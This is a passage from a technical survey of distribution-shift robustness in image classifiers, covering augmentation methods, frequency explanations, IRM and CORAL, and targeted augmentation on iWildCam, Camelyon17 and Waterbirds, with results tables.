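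Other methods combine simple operations, such as rotating an image, inverting its colours or posterising it (reducing the number of colour levels). AutoAugment searches for the combinations that give the best accuracy. RandAugment instead picks operations at random and applies them all at one strength, which the developer tunes.

A long chain of operations can make an image unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, avoid this by blending several short chains with the original:

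1. The program makes three altered copies of an image $x$, each with its own chain $c_i$ of one to three random operations.
2. It averages the copies with random weights $w_i$ that sum to 1.
3. It blends this average with the original, using another random weight $m$.

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

If $m$ is 0.6 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original contributes 60% of the final image and the three chains 20%, 12% and 8%.

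AugMix also changes the loss. The network makes one prediction for the original image, $p_{\text{orig}}$, and one for each of two augmented versions, $p_1$ and $p_2$. A second term then penalises disagreement between them:

$$L(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\, \text{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_1;\, p_2)$$

Here JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages how far each prediction is from the mean of the three. It is zero when all three agree.

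*The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced DeepAugment, which passes each image through an image-to-image network, such as one trained to compress images or increase their resolution. It zeroes or negates some of the network's weights and activations, so the output is a distorted picture of the same object. Untrained networks with random weights worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit comes from varied distortions rather than from anything the networks learned.

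### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

Researchers often test these methods on artificial corruptions. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds, including noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, at five severity levels, and CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Averaged over four architectures, AugMix reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% with standard training to 12.5%. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, reduced it to 23.5%. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, raised it slightly to 30.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed every operation from AugMix that overlapped with the test corruptions, so the network had not been trained on them.

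However, Taori and colleagues had argued that such gains do not carry over to natural shifts. *The Many Faces of Robustness* tested this claim on four new datasets:

- ImageNet-R, the test set of renditions, contains 30,000 images of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs from the web that were already blurry.
- StreetView StoreFronts contains photographs of businesses. The training images come from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, and each test set changes the year, the camera or the country.
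- DeepFashion Remixed contains photographs of clothing, with test sets that change the size of the item, the viewpoint, the zoom or how much of the item is hidden.

The table gives error rates in percent for a ResNet-50. Style transfer repaints training photographs in the style of artworks.

| Added augmentation | ImageNet photos, same 200 classes | Renditions | Real blur | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
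|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 63.9 | 58.7 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 56.9 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 51.7 | – | – |

On renditions, DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error by 10.7 points and left the error on ordinary photographs almost unchanged. This is clear evidence of effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy under the shift than accuracy on ordinary photographs would predict. The evidence for AugMix alone is weaker, because a plain ResNet-101 with the same 7.1% error on ordinary photographs has a 60.7% error on renditions, only 1.8 points higher than with AugMix.

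An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had errors of 25.1% on ordinary photographs and 68.6% on renditions, both higher than the plain ResNet-50's. So the gain on renditions that Taori and colleagues found for a network with denoising layers does not extend to adversarial training in general.

Gains on simulated blur carried over only partly to real blur. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the average error on ImageNet-C's blurs by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but reduced the error on real blurry photographs by 7 points. The two test sets contain different images and numbers of classes, so these reductions are not strictly comparable. The methods ranked similarly on both, which supports using simulated blur to choose between methods but not to predict how much they will help. The 0.2-point difference between AugMix and DeepAugment on the real photographs is well within the sampling error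 of about 1.6 points, because there are only 1,000 images.

Augmentation hardly helped on the French shopfronts. The error there was 28.6 to 29.5 points higher than on the North American ones, whichever method the researchers used. AugMix lowered the error by 1.3 points on the French images and 0.6 on the North American ones, while style transfer and DeepAugment made the model worse on both. French shops differ in their architecture and storefront design, and adding noise or posterising an image doesn't reproduce those differences. The changes of year and camera raised the error by no more than 1.4 points even without augmentation, so augmentation had little to correct.

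Results on DeepFashion Remixed were similar. AugMix raised the score (mean average precision) from 77.6 to 80.4 on the original distribution and from 55.1 to 57.3 on average under the shifts. Random erasing, which deletes rectangles from training images to simulate hidden objects, raised the score on heavily hidden clothing by only 1.4 points, less than the 2.0 points gained from style transfer, which doesn't simulate hidden objects.

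These results refute the claim that augmentation cannot help with natural shifts, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that it does not help with shifts unlike the changes it makes to images. Renditions and blur change texture and fine detail, which the augmentations also change, but a new country's buildings require a model to recognise different shapes and designs.

### Noise, fog and the frequency explanation

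Yin and colleagues use image frequencies to explain why noise augmentation helps with some corruptions and can hurt with others. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and carry its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. The researchers trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet images. Accuracy was above 30% on images with only low frequencies, which looked like blobs of colour, and above 50% on images with only high frequencies, in which a person could see almost nothing.

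A network trained in the ordinary way uses both low frequencies, which carry an image's coarse structure, and high frequencies, which carry its fine detail. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but natural images are much weaker at high frequencies, so the noise mostly obscures fine detail. A network trained on noisy images therefore learns to rely more on low frequencies. This helps with corruptions that damage fine detail, as noise and many kinds of blur do, but makes the network more vulnerable to corruptions that change low frequencies.

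Fog changes low frequencies because it varies slowly across an image. For contrast, the reason follows from a short calculation. Lowering contrast moves each pixel towards the image's mean brightness $\bar{x}$, so that a fraction $c$ of its distance from the mean remains:

$$C(x) - x = -(1-c)(x - \bar{x})$$

The change is a scaled copy of the image itself, and like the image it is strongest at low frequencies.

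Yin and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise of a fixed total size, restricted to a band of frequencies, to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the noise-trained one when the noise occupied only the lowest frequencies, but the noise-trained network did far better on high-frequency noise. Adversarial training has a similar effect. It lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29% in results by Ford and colleagues that Yin and colleagues cite.

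The trade-off does not always appear, however. *The Many Faces of Robustness* gives errors for separate ImageNet-C corruptions, on a scale where the older AlexNet network scores 100 and lower is better:

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | 80 | 75 | 66 | 71 |
| Speckle noise | 51 | 70 | 66 | 70 |
| Adversarial training | 91 | 97 | 118 | 111 |
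| AugMix | 67 | 64 | 65 | 57 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 46 | 50 | 54 | 48 |

Augmentation with speckle noise greatly reduced the error on Gaussian noise and had almost no effect on fog or contrast. Adversarial training increased the error most on fog and contrast, as the frequency explanation predicts. It also increased the error on noise and blur, because the model's accuracy on clean images had fallen so far.

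The last two rows show the benefit of using varied augmentations. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment improved accuracy on nearly all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) attributes AugMix's broad gains to its mix of operations that affect low, middle and high frequencies.

Yin and colleagues tested whether a model could be protected against fog by training it on "fog noise", low-frequency random noise whose average strength at each frequency matches that of the fog corruption. Accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3% on the most severe fog and from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) points out that natural images consist mainly of low frequencies, so random changes there destroy their normal statistics. Fog noise also darkens an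 image as often as it lightens it, which real fog does not do.

In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) looked for a more general rule by training three CIFAR-10 architectures without augmentation, with AugMix and with Gaussian noise, and comparing how each shift changes the strength of different frequencies. Accuracy was higher when the spectra of the training and test data were closer. Models trained with AugMix did better on reduced contrast and defocus blur, while those trained with Gaussian noise did better on Gaussian and impulse noise. In the fog-noise experiment, however, a close match in average spectrum made the model worse.

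Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also studied 33 ImageNet classifiers based on CLIP, a vision-language model trained on a very large collection of captioned images. They gradually replaced the strengths of the waves that make up an image with those from another image. They kept the waves' positions, which preserves the edges and outlines that people use to recognise objects. How steady a model's predictions stayed during this change predicted its accuracy under many shifts, often with an $R^2$ of 0.9 or more. But all 33 classifiers were blends of only three pairs of networks, so they provide less independent evidence than 33 separately trained classifiers would. No measure the researchers tried, including ordinary accuracy, was the best predictor in every setting.

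### The same operation on different datasets

Frequencies don't show whether an operation removes information that the task requires. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, approach this question through the attributes of an image, such as an object's shape and colour. They write the joint distribution of the attributes $y^1, \dots, y^K$ and the image $x$ as

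$$p(y^{1:K}, x) = p(y^{1:K})\; p(x \mid y^{1:K})$$

A shift changes how common attributes and their combinations are, but not how an image with given attributes looks. A good augmentation changes an attribute that the label does not depend on, and the result looks like a real image with the new value. If the task is to recognise shapes and the training data contain no green hearts, an operation that turns red hearts green supplies the missing examples.

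To see which RandAugment operations help, Wiles and colleagues trained models with one operation at a time, applying it to only some of the images. The test data contained attribute values missing from training. No operation gave a strong improvement on every dataset.

| Operation | Helps | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting colours | dSprites (flat shapes), Shapes3D (rendered 3D scenes) | MPI3D (objects on a robot arm), SmallNORB (toys), iWildCam (wildlife cameras) |
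| Changing colour | Most of the datasets | Camelyon17 (tumour slides) |

The attribute explanation fits some of these results. In SmallNORB, the shift is in camera angle, and inverting the colours doesn't imitate a new angle. But in MPI3D the shift is in colour, and inversion still did harm even though random colour changes were essential. Perhaps inversion produces colours too unlike the real ones.

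The harm on tumour slides is more surprising, because hospitals stain tissue differently, so colour is part of the shift. A generic colour change may produce stains that no hospital uses, or weaken colour differences that help identify a tumour. Targeted augmentation would vary the stain only within a realistic range.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that a model may waste capacity learning to ignore changes that never occur in use. They also found that hand-designed augmentations did poorly when the training set was small. They recommend using such augmentations when they imitate part of the real variation, but have no reliable way to choose the right ones without trying them.

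### Pretrained backbones and generated images

Most image classifiers now start from a backbone, a network already trained on a large dataset. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested augmentation with several backbones on datasets from the WILDS benchmark. For the three datasets in the table, the standard augmentation was a version of RandAugment. The figures after ± show the variation between training runs.

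| Test data | Score | ERM | ERM with RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | Accuracy | 70.8 ± 7.2 | 82.0 ± 7.4 |
| Satellite images, worst region | Accuracy | 34.8 ± 1.9 | 34.8 ± 1.5 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras | Macro F1 (averaged over species) | 32.0 ± 1.5 | 32.2 ± 1.2 |

RandAugment helped on the tumour slides, even though Wiles and colleagues found that its colour operation did harm there. A mixture of operations can therefore help even when one of them does not, although results varied so much between runs that the size of the gain is uncertain. RandAugment made almost no difference on the satellite images and wildlife photographs.

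The choice of backbone can also change which augmentation works best. With the benchmark's default backbone, Mixup reached 91.8% on the tumour slides, almost 10 points more than RandAugment. But across seven other backbones, including vision transformers, Mixup averaged 90.6% and RandAugment 91.1%. With RandAugment, these backbones ranged from 85.5% to 93.9%, so the choice of backbone mattered more than the choice between the two augmentations. The seven-backbone comparison did not include training without augmentation, so it cannot show how much augmentation contributed.

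Generated images could imitate shifts that simple operations cannot, such as a change in the architecture of buildings. Wiles and colleagues tested an early version of this idea with CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert images from one attribute value to another. It was the most consistently successful method against spurious correlations and gave smaller gains when attribute values were rare or missing. It requires attribute labels for training, and its usefulness depends on the quality of the generated images. These comparisons all predate the backbones of 2025 and 2026 and the widespread use of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They do not show whether generated images would help with geographic shifts, or whether current backbones still benefit from augmentation in the same cases.

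### Classes that lose accuracy

An augmentation can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found this in 2022 for random cropping and colour changes on ImageNet. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) describes their finding and extends the analysis to methods that mix images. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko et al., 2024) reports that individual ImageNet classes can lose up to 20% in accuracy.

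The loss occurs when an augmentation makes different classes look alike. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for sports cars and car wheels. A random crop of a sports car may show only a wheel but keep the label "sports car". The network then learns to give that label to some pictures of wheels, and accuracy on the wheel class falls. Colour changes can also make two bird species look alike if they differ mainly in plumage colour.

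Part of the measured loss comes from ImageNet's labels. Many photographs show objects from two classes but have only one label, so the test may count a correct answer as an error. Kirichenko and colleagues also found real losses, and adjusting the augmentation for particular classes improved accuracy on the affected ones by about 2.5%. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method that limits how much augmentation widens accuracy gaps between classes.

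These losses can matter more under a distribution shift. Suppose augmentation raises accuracy by 1 point on 980 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and lowers it by 20 points on the other 20. Average accuracy then rises by 0.58 points on a test set where all classes are equally common. But if those 20 classes make up more than about 5% of the images the model sees in deployment, augmentation lowers average accuracy.

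## Camera traps and tumour slides: invariance penalties and targeted augmentation

Photographs from a new camera and slides from a new hospital differ from the training data in ways that standard augmentation only partly imitates. Invariance penalties use data from several sites to discourage a network from relying on features that change from site to site, but they have rarely beaten ERM in careful comparisons. Targeted augmentation, which randomises a known spurious feature, has beaten ERM on both datasets described below. Unlike the penalties, it requires developers to know which feature is spurious.

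### iWildCam and Camelyon17

The iWildCam dataset in WILDS contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. A model must name the species in each photograph or recognise that the frame is empty, as about a third are. The training photographs come from 243 cameras and the test photographs from 48 others. Koh and colleagues score models by macro F1. For each species, the F1 score combines the share of the model's identifications that are correct with the share of that species' photographs it identifies. Macro F1 averages these scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

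A ResNet-50 trained with ERM scored 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from new cameras. The researchers chose the training cameras at random, so photographs from the new cameras should not be inherently much harder to classify.

Camelyon17 contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, and the task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. The patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth the validation data and a fifth the test data. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

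A DenseNet-121 trained with ERM reached 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. The 93.2% may be somewhat inflated, since the held-out patches came from the same slides as the training patches. Harder slides at the test hospital can't explain the whole gap, because when Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

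Camelyon17 results also vary a lot between runs. Across ten runs that differed only in their random seed, ERM's accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Koh and colleagues chose this hospital for the test set because its patches looked the most distinctive, so accuracy probably drops more there than it would at a typical new hospital.

### What IRM and CORAL look for

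Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same at every training site. Suppose tumour patches are stained darker than healthy ones at one hospital and lighter at another. A classifier that used darkness would need a positive weight at the first hospital and a negative one at the second. Cell shape might predict tumours equally well at both, so a single weight would work.

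To state this formally, let $\Phi$ be the part of the network that turns an input into features and $\beta$ the weights of the final linear classifier. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of training sites and $R^e$ the average loss at site $e$. The IRM objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R^e(\Phi,\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \beta \in \underset{\beta'}{\arg\min}\; R^e(\Phi,\beta') \;\text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}$$

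The first part is ERM with equal weight on every site. The constraint requires the same final classifier to be the best one at each site separately. Because this problem is very hard to solve directly, the usual implementation replaces the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} \Big[R^e(\Phi,\beta) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{\beta} R^e(\Phi,\beta)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

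The gradient $\nabla_\beta R^e$ measures how much the loss at site $e$ would change if the final weights changed a little. It is zero if the weights are already the best for that site. The developer chooses $\lambda$, which sets how strongly training penalises a non-zero gradient.

CORAL penalises differences between sites in the average of each last-layer feature and in how strongly each pair of features varies together. The penalty does not use the labels. If the features have similar distributions at every site, the classifier is less able to identify the site and use what it has learned about it.

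However, matching the distributions can remove useful information. A feature that records habitat has a different average at a savanna camera than at a forest camera, so CORAL penalises it even if habitat helps identify the animal. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) concludes that representations with the same distribution in every domain are neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance in a new domain.

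### Results on WILDS and DomainBed

The table compares both penalties with ERM, using macro F1 for iWildCam and percent accuracy for Camelyon17.

| Method | iWildCam, training cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, training hospitals | Camelyon17, validation hospital | Camelyon17, test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0 | 31.0 | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 |
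| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 |

Both penalties lowered accuracy at the test hospital. CORAL's loss of almost 11 points is unlikely to be due to chance, since each average has a standard error of about 2 to 2.6 points. IRM's loss of 6 points is less certain. Both methods did slightly better than ERM at the validation hospital, so a developer relying on those results would have picked a method that did worse at the test hospital. The penalty weights selected were also the smallest tested, which suggests that stronger penalties did not help.

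On iWildCam, CORAL scored 1.8 points higher than ERM, while IRM scored half as much as ERM. The IRM result may not be a fair test of the idea, because Koh and colleagues suspect that their estimate of the penalty is biased when a camera has few photographs. They also tried both penalties on seven other WILDS datasets. The only one where both beat ERM was CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, and they attribute that gain to their implementation, which sampled minority groups more often.

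Earlier papers had reported larger gains for methods of this kind. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that the comparisons behind these gains were unreliable because researchers used different networks and chose hyperparameters in different ways, or did not say how they chose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed that gives every method the same network and the same hyperparameter search budget. They used it to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks.

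ERM was a strong baseline. With a ResNet-50, standard augmentation and careful tuning, it exceeded the best published averages on the four datasets where this comparison was made. Under the same conditions, no method beat ERM's average over the seven datasets by more than one point. A 2021 version of the study, with fourteen algorithms, reached the same conclusion.

DomainBed includes a camera-trap dataset called Terra Incognita. Its results depend on which data the researchers used for model selection:

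| Data used for model selection | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training locations | 47.2 | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| Training locations left out one at a time | 46.2 | 44.0 | 48.1 |
| Images from the test location | 52.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 |

Neither penalty beat ERM consistently. Selecting models with images from the test location raised ERM's accuracy by 5.5 points, more than the difference between any two methods in the same row. But a developer who has no labelled images from the new location can't do this.

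IRM did much better on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which a digit's colour predicts the label in some domains and is misleading in another. IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5% with model selection on the test domain, but both were close to 52% with selection on the training domains. IRM can therefore help when the data closely fit its assumption, but model selection on the training domains did not find the settings that made it work.

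### Why IRM can keep site-specific features

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that even an exact solution of the IRM objective can rely on site-specific features when there are too few training sites, so better tuning would not necessarily fix IRM.

In their model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The invariant features have mean $y\mu_c$ at every site, while the site-specific features have mean $y\mu_e$, which differs between sites. There are $E$ training sites, each with unlimited data, and $d_e$ site-specific features. If the observed inputs are a linear function of these features, the result depends on which number is larger:

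- If $E > d_e$, the IRM solution uses only the invariant features, apart from some degenerate cases.
- If $E \le d_e$ and the site means are linearly independent, another solution also satisfies the constraint. It uses site-specific features and has a lower loss than the best predictor that ignores them, so IRM prefers it.

A small example shows how a site-specific feature can pass IRM's test. Suppose two properties of the stain, darkness and redness, have the following average values in tumour patches. Healthy patches have the same averages with the opposite sign, and the two properties vary independently, each with a variance of 1.

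| Hospital | Darkness | Redness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training hospital | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second training hospital | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New hospital | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The sum of the two properties has the same relation to the label at both training hospitals, although neither property does on its own. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same at both, so IRM's constraint allows the classifier to use it. At the new hospital, however, the sum predicts the wrong label. If the new hospital had been a third training site, no combination of the two properties would have had the same relation to the label at all three, and IRM's constraint would have excluded both.

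Each additional site can rule out one more combination of site-specific features. Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, so under the linear result a model would be protected against at most two such features, and hospitals probably differ in more ways. iWildCam has 243 training cameras, but outdoor backgrounds also vary in a great many ways.

The guarantee is weaker still for deep networks, which are not linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores site-specific features when an input resembles data from a training site and uses all features otherwise. It looks almost perfectly invariant on the training data, so it incurs hardly any penalty, but at a sufficiently different site it behaves like ERM on nearly every input.

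They do this by drawing a ball around each training site's average in the space of site-specific features. With 1,000 such features, a ball whose radius is 22% larger than the typical distance from the average misses fewer than one in ten trillion of that site's examples, so no realistic amount of training data would show what the predictor does outside the balls.

This proves that such a predictor exists, though gradient descent may not find it. Even so, it shows that a low IRM penalty on the training sites is not good evidence of invariance elsewhere. More varied training sites would help, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM should also do well once they cover the range of possible new sites.

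### Features that vary by site but still predict the label

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested another approach. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, and expect it to help if a developer happens to remove the ones that cause spurious correlations. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, worked out which features an augmentation should remove and which it should keep. They classify features by whether they vary between sites and whether they bear on the label across all possible sites:

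| | Bears on the label | Does not bear on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between sites | Habitat; tumour features related to cancer stage | Exact arrangement of trees; stain colour |
| Does not vary between sites | The animal's appearance | The direction the animal faces |

The features in the left-hand column are all core features, including habitat, even though habitat is part of the background. African elephants live in savannas but not in the forests of Guatemala, so habitat can determine which species it is when the animal is blurred or partly hidden. The site-specific features in the upper right cell are spurious because they can predict the label in a limited set of training sites but not across all sites.

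Generic augmentation, such as flipping an image, mostly changes the lower right cell. An augmentation designed for complete invariance randomises the whole upper row. Targeted augmentation randomises only the upper right cell.

For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues paste animals onto other backgrounds:

1. A segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the animal, separates it from its background.
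2. The program picks a random background from a training camera that has also recorded the same species.
3. It pastes the animal onto this background and keeps the original label.

An elephant may therefore appear in front of different trees, but it usually stays in a habitat where elephants live.

For Camelyon17, the targeted augmentation varies the colour of the stain. Pathologists dye tissue with hematoxylin and eosin, which show up as purple and pink. The augmentation converts each patch to a colour space based on the two dyes, changes the colours at random and converts the patch back. The cells keep their shapes, and the colours vary as they do in real staining, unlike the generic colour changes that did harm on these slides.

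### Why randomising only the spurious features works best

Gao and colleagues explain the advantage with a linear regression model. Each site $d$ has hidden attributes $\mu^{(d)}_{\text{robust}}$, such as habitat, and $\mu^{(d)}_{\text{spu}}$, such as the layout of the trees. The target depends on the object and on the first kind of attribute only:

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{robust}}^\top \mu^{(d)}_{\text{robust}} + \text{noise}$$

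The model receives noisy features that reflect the attributes, rather than the attributes themselves. The two kinds of attribute are independent across all possible sites, but in a small sample of sites they will be correlated by chance. If only three cameras recorded elephants and all three happen to face a fallen log, the log predicts elephants. A million more photographs from the same cameras would not correct this, because they would show the same log.

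Let $D$ be the number of training sites and $p_{\text{dom}}$ the number of features that vary by site, $p_{\text{robust}}$ of which are useful. Let $C$ be the extra squared error of a model that ignores all the site-dependent features, compared with the best possible linear model. Gao and colleagues prove how much extra error to expect at new sites, assuming unlimited data from each training site. The last column gives this error for 200 training sites, 5 useful and 500 spurious features, and attributes that vary ten times as much between sites as the features do within one.

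| Augmentation | Expected extra error at new sites | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None, or generic | At least $C\,(1 - D/p_{\text{dom}})$ when $D < p_{\text{dom}}$ | At least $0.60\,C$ |
| Randomises all site-dependent features | Exactly $C$ | $C$ |
| Randomises only the spurious ones | Shrinks at a rate of $\log D / D$ once $D$ is large enough | At most $0.06\,C$ |

Without augmentation, the model must estimate the role of 505 features from only 200 sites. Targeted augmentation reduces the number of features to 5, and 200 sites are enough to estimate their role. Randomising everything also solves this problem, but it discards habitat information that adding more sites cannot restore.

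The theorem assumes unlimited data per site, which puts generic augmentation at a disadvantage because its main benefit is to stop a model from memorising individual examples. In simulations with only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation did reduce the error at new sites, but with fewer than 1,000 sites it helped much less than targeted augmentation. The theory also assumes that targeted augmentation separates the two kinds of feature perfectly, whereas copying an animal into another photograph will only roughly preserve its habitat.

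### Gains on each dataset

Gao and colleagues compared their augmentations with ERM, generic augmentations such as RandAugment, and invariance methods including IRM and CORAL. They added a third dataset, BirdCalls, in which a model identifies birds in recordings from new microphones. The targeted augmentation for BirdCalls pastes bird calls onto other recordings from the same region and imitates different microphone settings.

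| Dataset | Score at new sites | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy (%) | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls | Macro F1 | 31.8 | 37.8 |

On iWildCam, the model trained with targeted augmentation was also above the line that relates accuracy at known cameras to accuracy at new ones, so it gained effective robustness. Generic augmentations only moved models along the line. The invariance methods were also above the line, but most scored lower than ERM at new cameras.

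The 15-point gain on Camelyon17 depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gao and colleagues found that Mixup lowered performance, but Liu and colleagues reached 91.8% with it at the same test hospital. Different starting weights or tuning may explain the disagreement. Stain augmentation is still the better-understood choice because it changes the feature known to differ between hospitals, but other methods can sometimes reach similar accuracy.

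A further experiment tested how much it matters to preserve habitat. Gao and colleagues repeated the pasting without restricting the choice of background:

| Training | iWildCam, new cameras | BirdCalls, new microphones |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Pasting onto any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Pasting onto a background that fits the species or region | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Preserving habitat added 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls, as the theory predicts. However, randomising the background without preserving habitat already gave more than half of the total gain on both datasets. In the linear model, by contrast, randomising everything is worse than doing nothing when data are plentiful. Real datasets have limited examples, and in Gao and colleagues' simulations with few examples, full randomisation also helped when there were few sites.

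### What a developer needs to know in advance

IRM and CORAL require only a record of which site each example came from. Targeted augmentation requires a known shortcut and a way to change it. For iWildCam, this takes animal masks and a list of the species seen at each camera. Camelyon17 requires a colour model of the two dyes, and BirdCalls requires boxes marking the time and frequencies of each call.

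Much of the advantage comes from this knowledge, so the comparison with IRM and CORAL is not quite like for like. Pathology researchers had already found that staining was the main difference between hospitals in similar datasets. WILDS therefore has two leaderboard tracks for Camelyon17, and the one for general-purpose algorithms excludes colour augmentation and pretrained networks.

Stain augmentation also addresses only differences in staining, so it would do little for a hospital whose patients are older or have a different cancer subtype. Because Koh and colleagues chose a test hospital whose slides looked unusual, Camelyon17 may make staining seem more important than it would be at most new hospitals.

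### Pretrained backbones

Strong pretrained networks have reduced the room for improvement from either approach. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP with and without their augmentations:

| Dataset | Augmentation | Training sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (accuracy, %) | None | 99.5 | 96.0 |
| | Stain colour | 99.4 | 97.1 |
| iWildCam (macro F1) | None | 55.6 | 43.5 |
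| | Pasting onto suitable backgrounds | 56.6 | 45.5 |

Even without augmentation, CLIP did better at new sites than the earlier networks did with augmentation. Targeted augmentation still added 1.1 points on Camelyon17 and 2 points on iWildCam. The Camelyon17 gain removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. Most of the improvement on Camelyon17 came from the larger backbone, and little room for improvement is left there. On iWildCam, an 11-point gap between known and new cameras remained.

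Liu and colleagues tested CORAL, an invariance penalty, on Camelyon17 with seven backbones. Their best result with CORAL was 94.7%, and their best with ERM and augmentation was 94.5%, a difference well within the variation between runs. For three of the backbones, the paper lists identical figures for CORAL and Mixup, which may be a copying error. On the other four, CORAL averaged 92.1% and ERM with Mixup averaged 92.8%. On this dataset, CORAL therefore seems to add nothing to a good backbone with suitable augmentation.

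Pretraining may help less when a shift is unlike anything in the pretraining data. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) found that CLIP models fine-tuned on a new task could lose more accuracy under a mild shift of this kind than networks trained from scratch. Further training on examples of the shift made the CLIP models considerably more robust. This suggests that targeted augmentation could still help with specialised images, although the experiments used altered versions of simple image datasets rather than tumour slides or camera-trap photos.

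These results are all from 2022 and 2023 and do not show whether either approach improves backbones from 2025 and 2026. If newer backbones start from higher accuracy, any gain on Camelyon17 will be small, because the augmented CLIP model already reached 97.1%. Larger gains are possible on iWildCam, but some of its labels are wrong, which limits the score any model can reach by an unknown amount.

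## Waterbirds: reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

In Waterbirds, the test images come from the same four groups as the training images but in different proportions, so this is a subpopulation shift rather than a shift to new sites. Giving the rare groups more weight raises worst-group accuracy from about 64% to about 90%, but much of this gain disappears if training continues until the network fits every training image. Retraining only the final layer works about as well as training the whole network with reweighted groups, which suggests that ERM often learns the right features but gives them too little weight.

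### How Waterbirds was built

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from two existing image collections, CUB and Places. CUB contains bird photographs with species names and masks that mark each bird's outline. The researchers labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds, then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph from Places. Water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have a matching background.

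| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% |

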